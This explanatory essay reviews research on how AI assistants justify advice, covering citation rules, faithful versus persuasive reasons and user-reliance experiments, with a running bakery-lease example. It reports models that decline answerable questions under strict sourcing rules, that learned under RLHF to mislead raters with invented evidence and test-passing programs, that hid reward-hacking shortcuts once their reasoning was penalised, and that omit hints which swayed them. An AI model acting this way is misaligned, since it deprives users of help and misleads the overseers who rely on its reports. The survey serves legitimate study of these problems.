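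Much of this is sensible. A source that is usually right deserves more weight than a user's hunch, and a model that ignored its search results couldn't find this year's footfall. The researchers also found that models which resisted false claims tended to resist true ones. In a test that included questions the models had initially answered wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

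A model may give a claim undeserved weight because of its label. If a search tool returns a franchise seller's profit estimate, the model may trust the estimate more because it came from the tool. The experiments used short statements about exam questions, so they don't show how often this happens with real web pages. They do suggest that "the assistant looked it up" is a weak reason for the owner to believe a figure, so the owner needs to know where the assistant found it.

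### Cite or abstain

One response to these problems is a strict rule that an assistant may make only claims it can cite and must otherwise say it found no source.

People seldom open citations, and they can't tell from the wording which sentences came from a document and which the model added. *CiteEval* (2025) points out that a citation on a partly supported sentence may lead users to trust the whole sentence. Requiring support for every claim would reduce the risk users run by not checking.

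Mohammadi's results suggest that assistants can come close to following the rule, and anyone can check whether they do by opening the cited pages. Judging whether an assistant's forecasts are good is much harder. The rule also prevents guesses where they would do the most harm. A wrong figure for a visa requirement can ruin an application, so it is better for the assistant to say it doesn't know and for the applicant to look elsewhere. In the lease example, the assistant can truthfully say that no source forecasts this shop's sales, which might prompt the owner to run a weekend stall before signing.

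However, a strict rule can withhold many correct answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model with no documents correctly answered 83.7% of 147 questions about well-known subjects. When it was given three off-topic passages and told to answer only from them, it declined every question. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that one model left 74.9% of questions unanswered when given a fixed set of retrieved abstracts, compared with 22.6% when given none. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that some models also decline when the documents do contain the answer.

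Whether an unsourced answer is worth giving depends on how much harm a wrong one would do. Suppose 60% of an assistant's unsourced answers are right. Giving them does more good than harm if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, because 0.6/0.4 is 1.5. That may well be true for advice on what to stock in a new shop, but it probably isn't for a visa requirement. The harm also depends on whether users know that the answer has no source, since those who know are more likely to check it before acting.

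In those tests, the model could have found the answers in a better document. But nobody has written down the shop's future sales, so searching again won't help. An assistant that followed the rule strictly could report the rent and the footfall but couldn't tell the owner what to conclude from them.

The rule may also encourage padding. An assistant that must cite something has a reason to attach the closest page it can find, and Ding and colleagues' results suggest that users will trust it more if it does. Seo and colleagues found that as the number of citations in an answer grew, the share from unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%, while the share that misrepresented the cited page fell from 35% to 28%. This comparison doesn't show that a citation rule causes padding, but it does suggest that a developer who adopts one should check the quality of the sources as well as how many claims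 have them.

### Citing the premises and marking the inference

A middle course is for the assistant to cite the facts that have sources and mark everything else as its own. In the footfall example, the council and the letting agent each supplied a count, but the assumption that 2% of passers-by would buy something has no source. The assistant would cite the counts, say that the 2% is its own guess, and present the recommendation as an inference from the counts and the guess.

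The owner can then improve the guess. If the first shop sells to 3% of the people who walk past, the council's count implies 180 customers on a Saturday instead of 120. That is above the 150 the shop needs, so the disagreement between the two counts no longer affects the decision. The original advice would have depended on a number with no source even if every citation had been perfect.

Each mark has to show which part of a sentence it covers. *CiteEval* gives the example of a sentence saying that a network hub repeats everything it receives while a switch can direct traffic. The cited source covers only the hub. *CiteEval* lets the model mark anything from its own knowledge with the number 0. On the lease, "6,000 people pass on a Saturday, enough to support a bakery" would need a citation for the first half and a similar mark for the second.

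Assistants won't always put the marks in the right places. The models in *Cited but Unused* attached ordinary citations to claims from memory, though these were small models. The models in Mohammadi's test overstated the documents even when told to stay within them. A cited premise can therefore still be partly the assistant's own work.

Some evidence suggests that users respond to such marks. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 people pairs of answers, one of higher quality than the other, and asked which they trusted more. They then added explanations, including lists of sources for some of the better answers and warnings that some of the weaker ones had no traceable origin. Participants favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing the explanations and in 165 afterwards.

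The unsourced answers in that study were worse by design, so the warning was never misleading. But a good unsourced forecast would carry the same warning as a bad one. Some participants also said they didn't care about sources for subjective questions, which may be reasonable when deciding how much risk to take but not when estimating the footfall.

Warning people that a claim may lack support doesn't always change what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that marked which claims in an AI-written answer had support in a set of scientific papers. Participants trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when editing it, apparently because checking took too much effort. A study this small could have missed a modest change in reliance.

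That is a reason to use few marks and put them where they matter most. A warning on every sentence would help the bakery owner less than knowing that the recommendation depends on 2% of passers-by buying something, that this figure is a guess, and that running a weekend stall outside the empty shop would provide a better one.

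## Convincing, sound and faithful reasons

Even when the assistant marks an inference as its own, the bakery owner still has to judge the reasons for it. Reasons are convincing if they are likely to make a reader accept the conclusion, whether or not it is true. They are sound if their premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as the assistant claims. They are faithful if they are the considerations that actually produced the model's answer. You would test the first by studying readers, the second by studying the lease and the street, and the third by studying the model.

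### How the three properties come apart

Suppose the assistant says that second bakeries in market towns usually break even within two years, so this one probably will too. The owner may find this convincing because it sounds like a research finding. If the assistant made the figure up, the argument is unsound.

Reasons can also be sound but unfaithful. Suppose the assistant advises against the lease because the owner sounds nervous. It then writes that the shop needs 150 customers on a Saturday and that 2% of the 6,000 people who pass is only 120. If those figures are right, they are a good reason not to sign, but the owner's tone produced the answer. An excited owner with the same figures might have got the opposite advice. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the one is a real example.

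An assistant can also report its real reasons when they are bad. It might forecast the shop's sales from the letting agent's count of 11,000 passers-by and say so. If the agent counted in December, the forecast is too high for the rest of the year, but the owner can at least see where it came from and correct it.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. According to the thesis, a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide that a model relied on spurious correlations or on evidence that doesn't support its answer.

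### How training can produce convincing errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train an assistant on people's preferences. People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Raters reward answers that persuade them, so when they can't check a hard claim in the time they have, a convincing wrong answer gets as high a rating as a right one.

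Training can raise an assistant's scores either by correcting its mistakes or by making them harder to see. When the assistant can't find the right answer, training can raise its scores only by making the mistake harder to see. This is possible because the assistant can write an argument for whatever answer it has given.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They trained a small model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice. They did this with two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. They also trained another small model to write programs, rewarding it when a program passed its two simplest tests. This was meant to imitate human raters, who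 mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of this kind of reading, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

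RLHF raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the models more accurate. The table gives the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The last two columns give the probability, calculated from those shares, that an answer is right if it convinced a rater. The calculation assumes that half of all answers are right and, generously, that every right answer convinces the rater.

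| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Chance a convincing answer is right, before | Chance a convincing answer is right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% | 61% |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 68% | 59% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 77% | 68% |

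Raters used the full three minutes on passages from both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from after RLHF, so laziness doesn't explain the change.

After RLHF, the model's wrong arguments were better constructed. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one answer after RLHF, about open-access publishing, the model made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The earlier model might switch sides partway through an argument, which revealed the error, but after RLHF the model argued consistently for the wrong option. Its wrong programs also became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's more readable attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%.

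When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which indicates that the reward caused most of the problem. For a five-year sales forecast, though, developers have no correct answer to reward. The models were small and are now old, and the raters had only minutes, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's assistants. The bakery owner has more time than the raters did but has no passage that contains the answer.

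### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger study, tested what happens to accuracy when developers deliberately make models more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. It covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. An AI model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample, its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers.

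Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. Asking models to focus on facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive, raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6 but made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

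In one method, which resembles RLHF, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move someone's opinion. Open models then wrote at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, and the researchers used the one with the highest prediction. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was small, perhaps because the method only chose among replies that the models would have written anyway. Training the same models to imitate earlier successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive, so training on persuasive material doesn't always reduce accuracy.

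The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't change more minds. The total number of claims mattered more, and each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

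*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In typed conversations of about 14 minutes, the debaters moved people's opinions by an average of 8.3 points. AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more, and also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

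The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, but they were still 4.1 points behind. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. At the debaters' pace, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

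Another experiment gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with a fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Such effects fade. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. Fading does little to help the bakery owner, who will still be bound by a five-year lease.

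Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. An owner who feels well informed after a long conversation therefore has weak evidence of having heard the truth.

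These experiments differ from ordinary advice because the models had instructions to persuade. The owner also knows far more about bakeries than most people know about the details of public policy. Good evidence should change people's minds, so persuading someone isn't a fault in itself. Some of the AI models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. Whether the owner is talking to a more or less accurate model depends mostly on who developed it.

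### Planting a hint

Nobody can observe a model's real reasons directly, so researchers test faithfulness by indirect methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that these methods rest on different assumptions and can reach different verdicts on different tasks and models. A common one is to plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
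2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different answer.
3. Pick out the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its rationale mentions the hint in those cases.

Suppose a model changes its answer on 30 out of 100 questions when given a hint, and mentions the hint on 12 of those 30, or 40%. Some of those answers might have changed anyway, because models vary from one attempt to the next. If five of them would have changed to the same answer when asked again without a hint, the hint caused only about 25 changes, and the rate of mentioning it is closer to 48%.

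In the bakery case, the hint might be "my brother-in-law owns six shops and would sign". If adding this sentence changes the recommendation but the assistant still cites only rent and footfall, its reasons leave out what caused the change.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) summarise the earlier results in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often relied on hidden cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering also seldom mentioned such cues, even when the cues had clearly influenced their answers.

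Tapwal and colleagues had language models judge which of two summaries of a document was better, one from a language model and the other from older software. They changed only the labels, which could be absent, correct, swapped or replaced with an impressive-looking badge that carried no information. Misleading labels substantially affected the judges' verdicts and explanations. The researchers also checked whether explanations moved towards the label even when the verdict stayed the same.

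This measures something slightly different from faithfulness, because a judge that preferred a summary for its label would fail the test even if its explanation faithfully gave that reason. The researchers' remedy may still be useful for advice. They had each judge write notes on every summary, with quotations from the document, and then score and rank the summaries from the notes without editing them. This made the judges markedly less sensitive to the labels. The bakery owner could similarly ask for the evidence on both sides, with quotations from the documents, before asking for a recommendation.

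Hint tests show only whether a rationale leaves out one planted influence, not whether it leaves out others. A model might also use the hint to find its own mistake and then give good reasons for the new answer, so leaving out the hint isn't always serious. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint has no influence to disclose. They quote Anthropic as writing in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning is faithful. Some hints still influence leading models, though, such as the answers that Shapira and colleagues attributed to credible sources.

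### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues start from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. Suppose a model concludes that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as an important reason. A second patient is much younger but otherwise the same. Reading the explanation should help someone predict the model's conclusion about the second patient.

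In the study, other AI models did the guessing. They saw the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and they made one prediction with the explanation and one without. The researchers then worked out what share of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 33%. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions less accurate.

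The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as medical diagnosis, employees who might quit and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. This is good evidence that such explanations have some value as a guide to the model.

Most of the gain may not depend on any special self-knowledge in the model. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. For the leading models, these substitutes produced average gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. A model's own explanation was better in all five model families, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes may have worked because the models weigh the evidence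 in similar ways, in which case both kinds of explanation could be fairly faithful.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Many people would accept the stated principle, and nothing in the first answer shows that the model wouldn't stick to it.

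Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most on questions about diabetes, at 43%. Some of the shortfall comes from models answering inconsistently, which no explanation could predict. But for one model the researchers checked, Qwen3-32B, knowing its usual answers perfectly would have given a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

The questions all had two possible answers and came mostly from tables of data, so the results may not apply to a long conversation about a lease. The owner can still use the method. If the assistant says that high rent is the main reason not to sign, the owner can ask again in a new conversation with the rent halved. If the advice stays the same over several attempts, rent probably wasn't the main reason.

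An assistant can be predictable and faithful but still give bad reasons. For example, it could always recommend shops with green doors and always give that as its reason, even though a green door doesn't make a shop better.

### Penalising what a model admits

Penalising a model's bad reasons in order to improve them can make its reasons less faithful. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task, as when a program detects a test and prints the expected result.

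Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a model whose use of shortcut-related words fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model less likely to mention its shortcuts.

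Anyone who counted mentions would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had become more common. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). This was one small run and not part of any product, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

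Advice could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer penalises an assistant whenever it writes in its reasoning that the user seems excited and would like to hear yes. That might stop the assistant from being influenced by the user's mood, or only from mentioning it.

### Whether an unfaithful rationale justifies anything

An unfaithful rationale may still justify a recommendation, even though the stated reasons played no part in producing it and the assistant would have recommended the same thing without them.

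That criticism of the assistant is fair, but it doesn't settle what the owner should believe. A student might copy an answer from the back of a textbook and then write out a correct proof. Anyone who can follow the proof has an excellent reason to accept the answer, even though the student didn't use it to get the answer. Similarly, if the assistant points out that the lease has no break clause, and the owner confirms this by reading it, the owner has a reason for caution whatever produced the advice. Goldman calls this direct argumentative justification.

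An owner who can't judge the assistant's reasons may still find them reassuring, because an assistant that mentions rent, footfall and the competition across the road seems to have thought carefully. The owner is then treating the rationale as a sign of the process behind it, as in Goldman's indirect justification. That sign is worthless if the model would have written an equally thorough rationale for the opposite answer, so for this owner an unfaithful rationale does fail to justify the advice.

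Many readers can check each reason but can't tell what is missing. Suppose ten equally important facts bear on the lease, five for signing and five against. An assistant that settles on "sign" and then looks for support could list the five in favour, and each would survive checking. An owner who assumed the list came from a balanced search would become much too confident, even though the assistant could have written an equally good list against signing. How the assistant arrived at its reasons therefore matters even to a competent reader, unless that reader already knows the main considerations. The owner can reduce the problem by opening a new conversation and asking for the strongest case against signing.

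Faithful reasons also wouldn't help an owner who can't judge them. If the assistant honestly reports that its forecast uses the letting agent's December count, that helps only an owner who realises that December is unusual. Any other owner would need to know how often the assistant's forecasts for similar shops turn out to be right.

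## Experiments that compare sources with explanations

Researchers can measure whether a justification helps people who can't judge an answer for themselves. They show people a mixture of right and wrong answers from an AI system, vary the justification given with them, and count how often people accept the right answers and the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer counts as overreliance.

In an early experiment of this kind, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked whether claims were true. The experiment compared how much a language model's explanations helped them with how much passages found by a search engine did. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages, especially when mistakes would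 be serious. However, each group had only 16 people, and no group saw an answer with links to its sources.

### Sources and explanations side by side

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those cases. The researchers then had everyone try the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. This changed only 3 of 47 final answers, although participants became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8.

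Checking sources looked more promising. In 11 cases, participants answered correctly even though ChatGPT gave them a wrong answer, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked a source and found the error.

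The main experiment tested this on 308 US adults. The researchers wrote factual questions with two possible answers, based on children's books of surprising facts, and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right on four of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but agreed not to search the web.

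The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a participant's agreement, which is the rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
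| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

A ratio below 1 means that people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. This happened because the researchers picked questions that most people guess wrong on their own, so comparing rows is more informative. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5, a difference the researchers report as not significant. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these two effects was significant.

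Explanations also left people equally satisfied with right and wrong answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated Theta's justification 5.52 when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, about two-thirds of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, only 28% did, whether or not the answer was correct. With only sources, 34% wanted to ask more about right answers and 47% about wrong ones.

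Which format produces the most correct decisions depends on how often the assistant is right. With Theta right half the time, participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources only and 51.5% with both. Suppose the agreement rates stayed the same for an assistant that is right with probability a. Sources and explanations together would then beat sources alone if

79.9a + 23.1(1 − a) > 73.4a + 31.8(1 − a)

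This holds when a is above about 57%. By the same calculation, even explanations alone would beat sources alone when a is above about 75%. But if an assistant is usually right, almost anything that makes people agree with it will raise their score, including a justification that tells them nothing. A balanced measure avoids this problem by giving right and wrong answers equal weight.

### Unopened sources and visible contradictions

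Most participants got little from the links, because 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they left the sources closed, and 19.5% if Theta gave no sources. People who open sources may be more careful, so opening them may not account for the whole difference.

Participants who opened a source still agreed with 63% of Theta's wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some links led to general pages, such as the CIA's profile of Brazil, where the reader had to find the right figure and do a calculation. An assistant can save its user that work by quoting the relevant line.

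Twenty-nine participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". Distrusting an answer without sources is reasonable when the question is about Brazil's population, since an assistant that can't find a source for that has probably made a mistake. It doesn't work for the bakery's future sales, because good and bad forecasts will both lack a source. Trusting an answer because it has citations is no safer, since even random citations can raise people's trust.

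Contradictions were a better clue that an answer was wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. But it makes sense that people would catch contradictions, because they can do so without knowing the subject.

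However, users can't count on finding contradictions in wrong answers. As described earlier, training on human approval made one model's arguments for its wrong answers more consistent.

### Reasons for and against an answer

The explanations in Kim and colleagues' main experiment were one-sided because the researchers had asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether it helps to also give the case against an answer. They wanted participants who couldn't check the answer but could follow the reasons, so they gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges.

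Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer alone:** participants saw no reasons.
- **One-sided reasons:** another model explained why the answer was correct.
- **Two-sided reasons:** that model gave up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect.
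- **Full reasoning:** participants saw everything that DeepSeek R1 had written while working on the problem.
- **Summary:** participants saw a short version of that reasoning.

| Condition | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| One-sided reasons | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Two-sided reasons | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |
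| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |

If half of an assistant's answers are right, a ratio of 1.11 means an answer people accept has a 53% chance of being right. One-sided reasons would raise that to 56%. Two-sided reasons, the best condition, would raise it to 59%, so about two in five accepted answers would still be wrong.

Two-sided reasons were the only kind that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. But about 60% of participants' judgements were correct whether they saw two-sided reasons or the full reasoning. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than those who saw two-sided reasons.

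The differences are also uncertain. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so it could easily be off by 10 points. The paper's appendix compares each of the other conditions with two-sided reasons. Participants who saw the answer alone made significantly fewer correct judgements (p = 0.032), and those who saw one-sided reasons accepted significantly more wrong answers (p = 0.017). None of the other ten comparisons of accuracy and acceptance was significant, including the difference in overall accuracy between one-sided and two-sided reasons (p = 0.46). If the conditions did not differ and the twelve tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 nearly half the time.

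Palod and colleagues describe one-sided reasons and full reasoning as persuasive but not informative, which is harsher than their figures support. Compared with the answer alone, one-sided reasons raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed it for wrong ones. In the introduction, they also say both significantly increased false trust, meaning the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in the results, participants who saw no reasons had the highest share, at 47.3%. The appendix includes no test of either condition against the answer alone, so the apparent benefit may also be due to chance.

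### What the case against an answer adds

Two-sided reasons could help because they include considerations that an assistant defending its answer would leave out, such as the fact that the letting agent counted passers-by in December. The owner could have asked when the count took place, but only if they had thought to.

Giving the case against an answer helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if that case is stronger when the answer is wrong. Otherwise it makes them more doubtful about every answer. Some of that seems to have happened here, since participants who saw two-sided reasons accepted wrong answers 11 points less often than those who saw one-sided reasons, but also accepted right answers 6 points less often.

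The paper's example shows how weak the case against an answer can be. DeepSeek R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and the other model had to generate reasons why the answer might be incorrect. It listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that the answer contained any of them. The equivalent for the lease would be "sales may be lower than expected", which is true of every shop. An objection is more useful if the owner can look into it and it wouldn't apply equally to a good lease. Likewise, a reason in favour is more useful if the owner can look into it and it wouldn't apply equally to a bad one.

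The full reasoning may have helped in a different way, because it included hesitations and second thoughts that a tidy explanation would have left out. Participants said that 43.5% of the reasoning records didn't help them understand how the model had reached its answer, and they accepted only 36% of the answers in those cases. Based on the published percentages, about 56% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 45% where participants found the reasoning helpful, so an unhelpful record was weak evidence of a mistake.

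Participants preferred the one-sided reasons. They rated 83% of them as helpful for understanding how the model got its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards. Nine of the 16 people in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study also took ChatGPT's explanations as an at least partly faithful account of how it worked. An owner who asks an assistant how it decided may therefore be most satisfied with the least faithful reply.

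### Evidence on the same page

Kim and colleagues' participants had to leave the page to read a source, which may be why so few did. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same page, one click away. Their 208 participants judged eight claims taken from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a model's verdict (half were wrong), the model's stated certainty and two boxes that opened to show documents the model had used. They could then use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

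One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.05 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.93 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.22 |

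The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can inspect the evidence. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

That reading is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because every group had the evidence. The group that saw explanations of the verdict also used wrong verdicts 4 percentage points more often than the group that saw none. The experiment had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed one this small. Kim and colleagues found an increase of about 5 points when they added explanations without sources.

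Explanations reduced how much people read. In the group without them, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. This may be harmless if the explanation is faithful to the documents, but it is riskier if the assistant has picked out convenient passages, because readers are less likely to see the rest.

These explanations were unusually easy to check. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model labeled this false, and its explanation included a quote from a document: a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A participant could open the document and look for the quote. Several participants said they had noticed when the evidence didn't match the verdict.

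Participants had more trouble judging the documents themselves, because the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Some treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible, without knowing who had produced them. People might likewise find an AI assistant's unsourced claim more credible if it includes a precise figure.

The ratios of about 2 are much higher than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Easier access to evidence could explain this, but so could other differences between the experiments. Kim and colleagues chose questions that mislead people, and their participants had to pick one of two answers, whereas the participants here could ask for more research when they were unsure.

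### Calculations that people can follow

Some claims rest on a calculation instead of a document. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* reports two experiments, each with 90 people, on claims about visitors to an online shop. For example, a chatbot might report that 31.3% of the shop's South African mobile visitors added an item to their basket but never reached the checkout. In the researchers' system, a user who hovers over the number sees that 67.3% of those visitors added an item, 36% reached the checkout, and 31.3% is the difference.

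Being able to inspect these steps tended to raise people's confidence in correct claims and lower it in incorrect ones. People who saw this kind of citation also rated incorrect claims as less accurate than people who saw computer code did.

The comparison with code is the most useful for unsourced advice. Code can record completely how a chatbot got a number and still be little use to someone who can't read it. The citations gave similar information in steps a shopkeeper could follow. However, the researchers measured how accurate the claims seemed, which may not predict what people would do with them. Their fact-checking tool also marks mismatched figures in red, so it may have done much of the checking for its users.

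### What people could check

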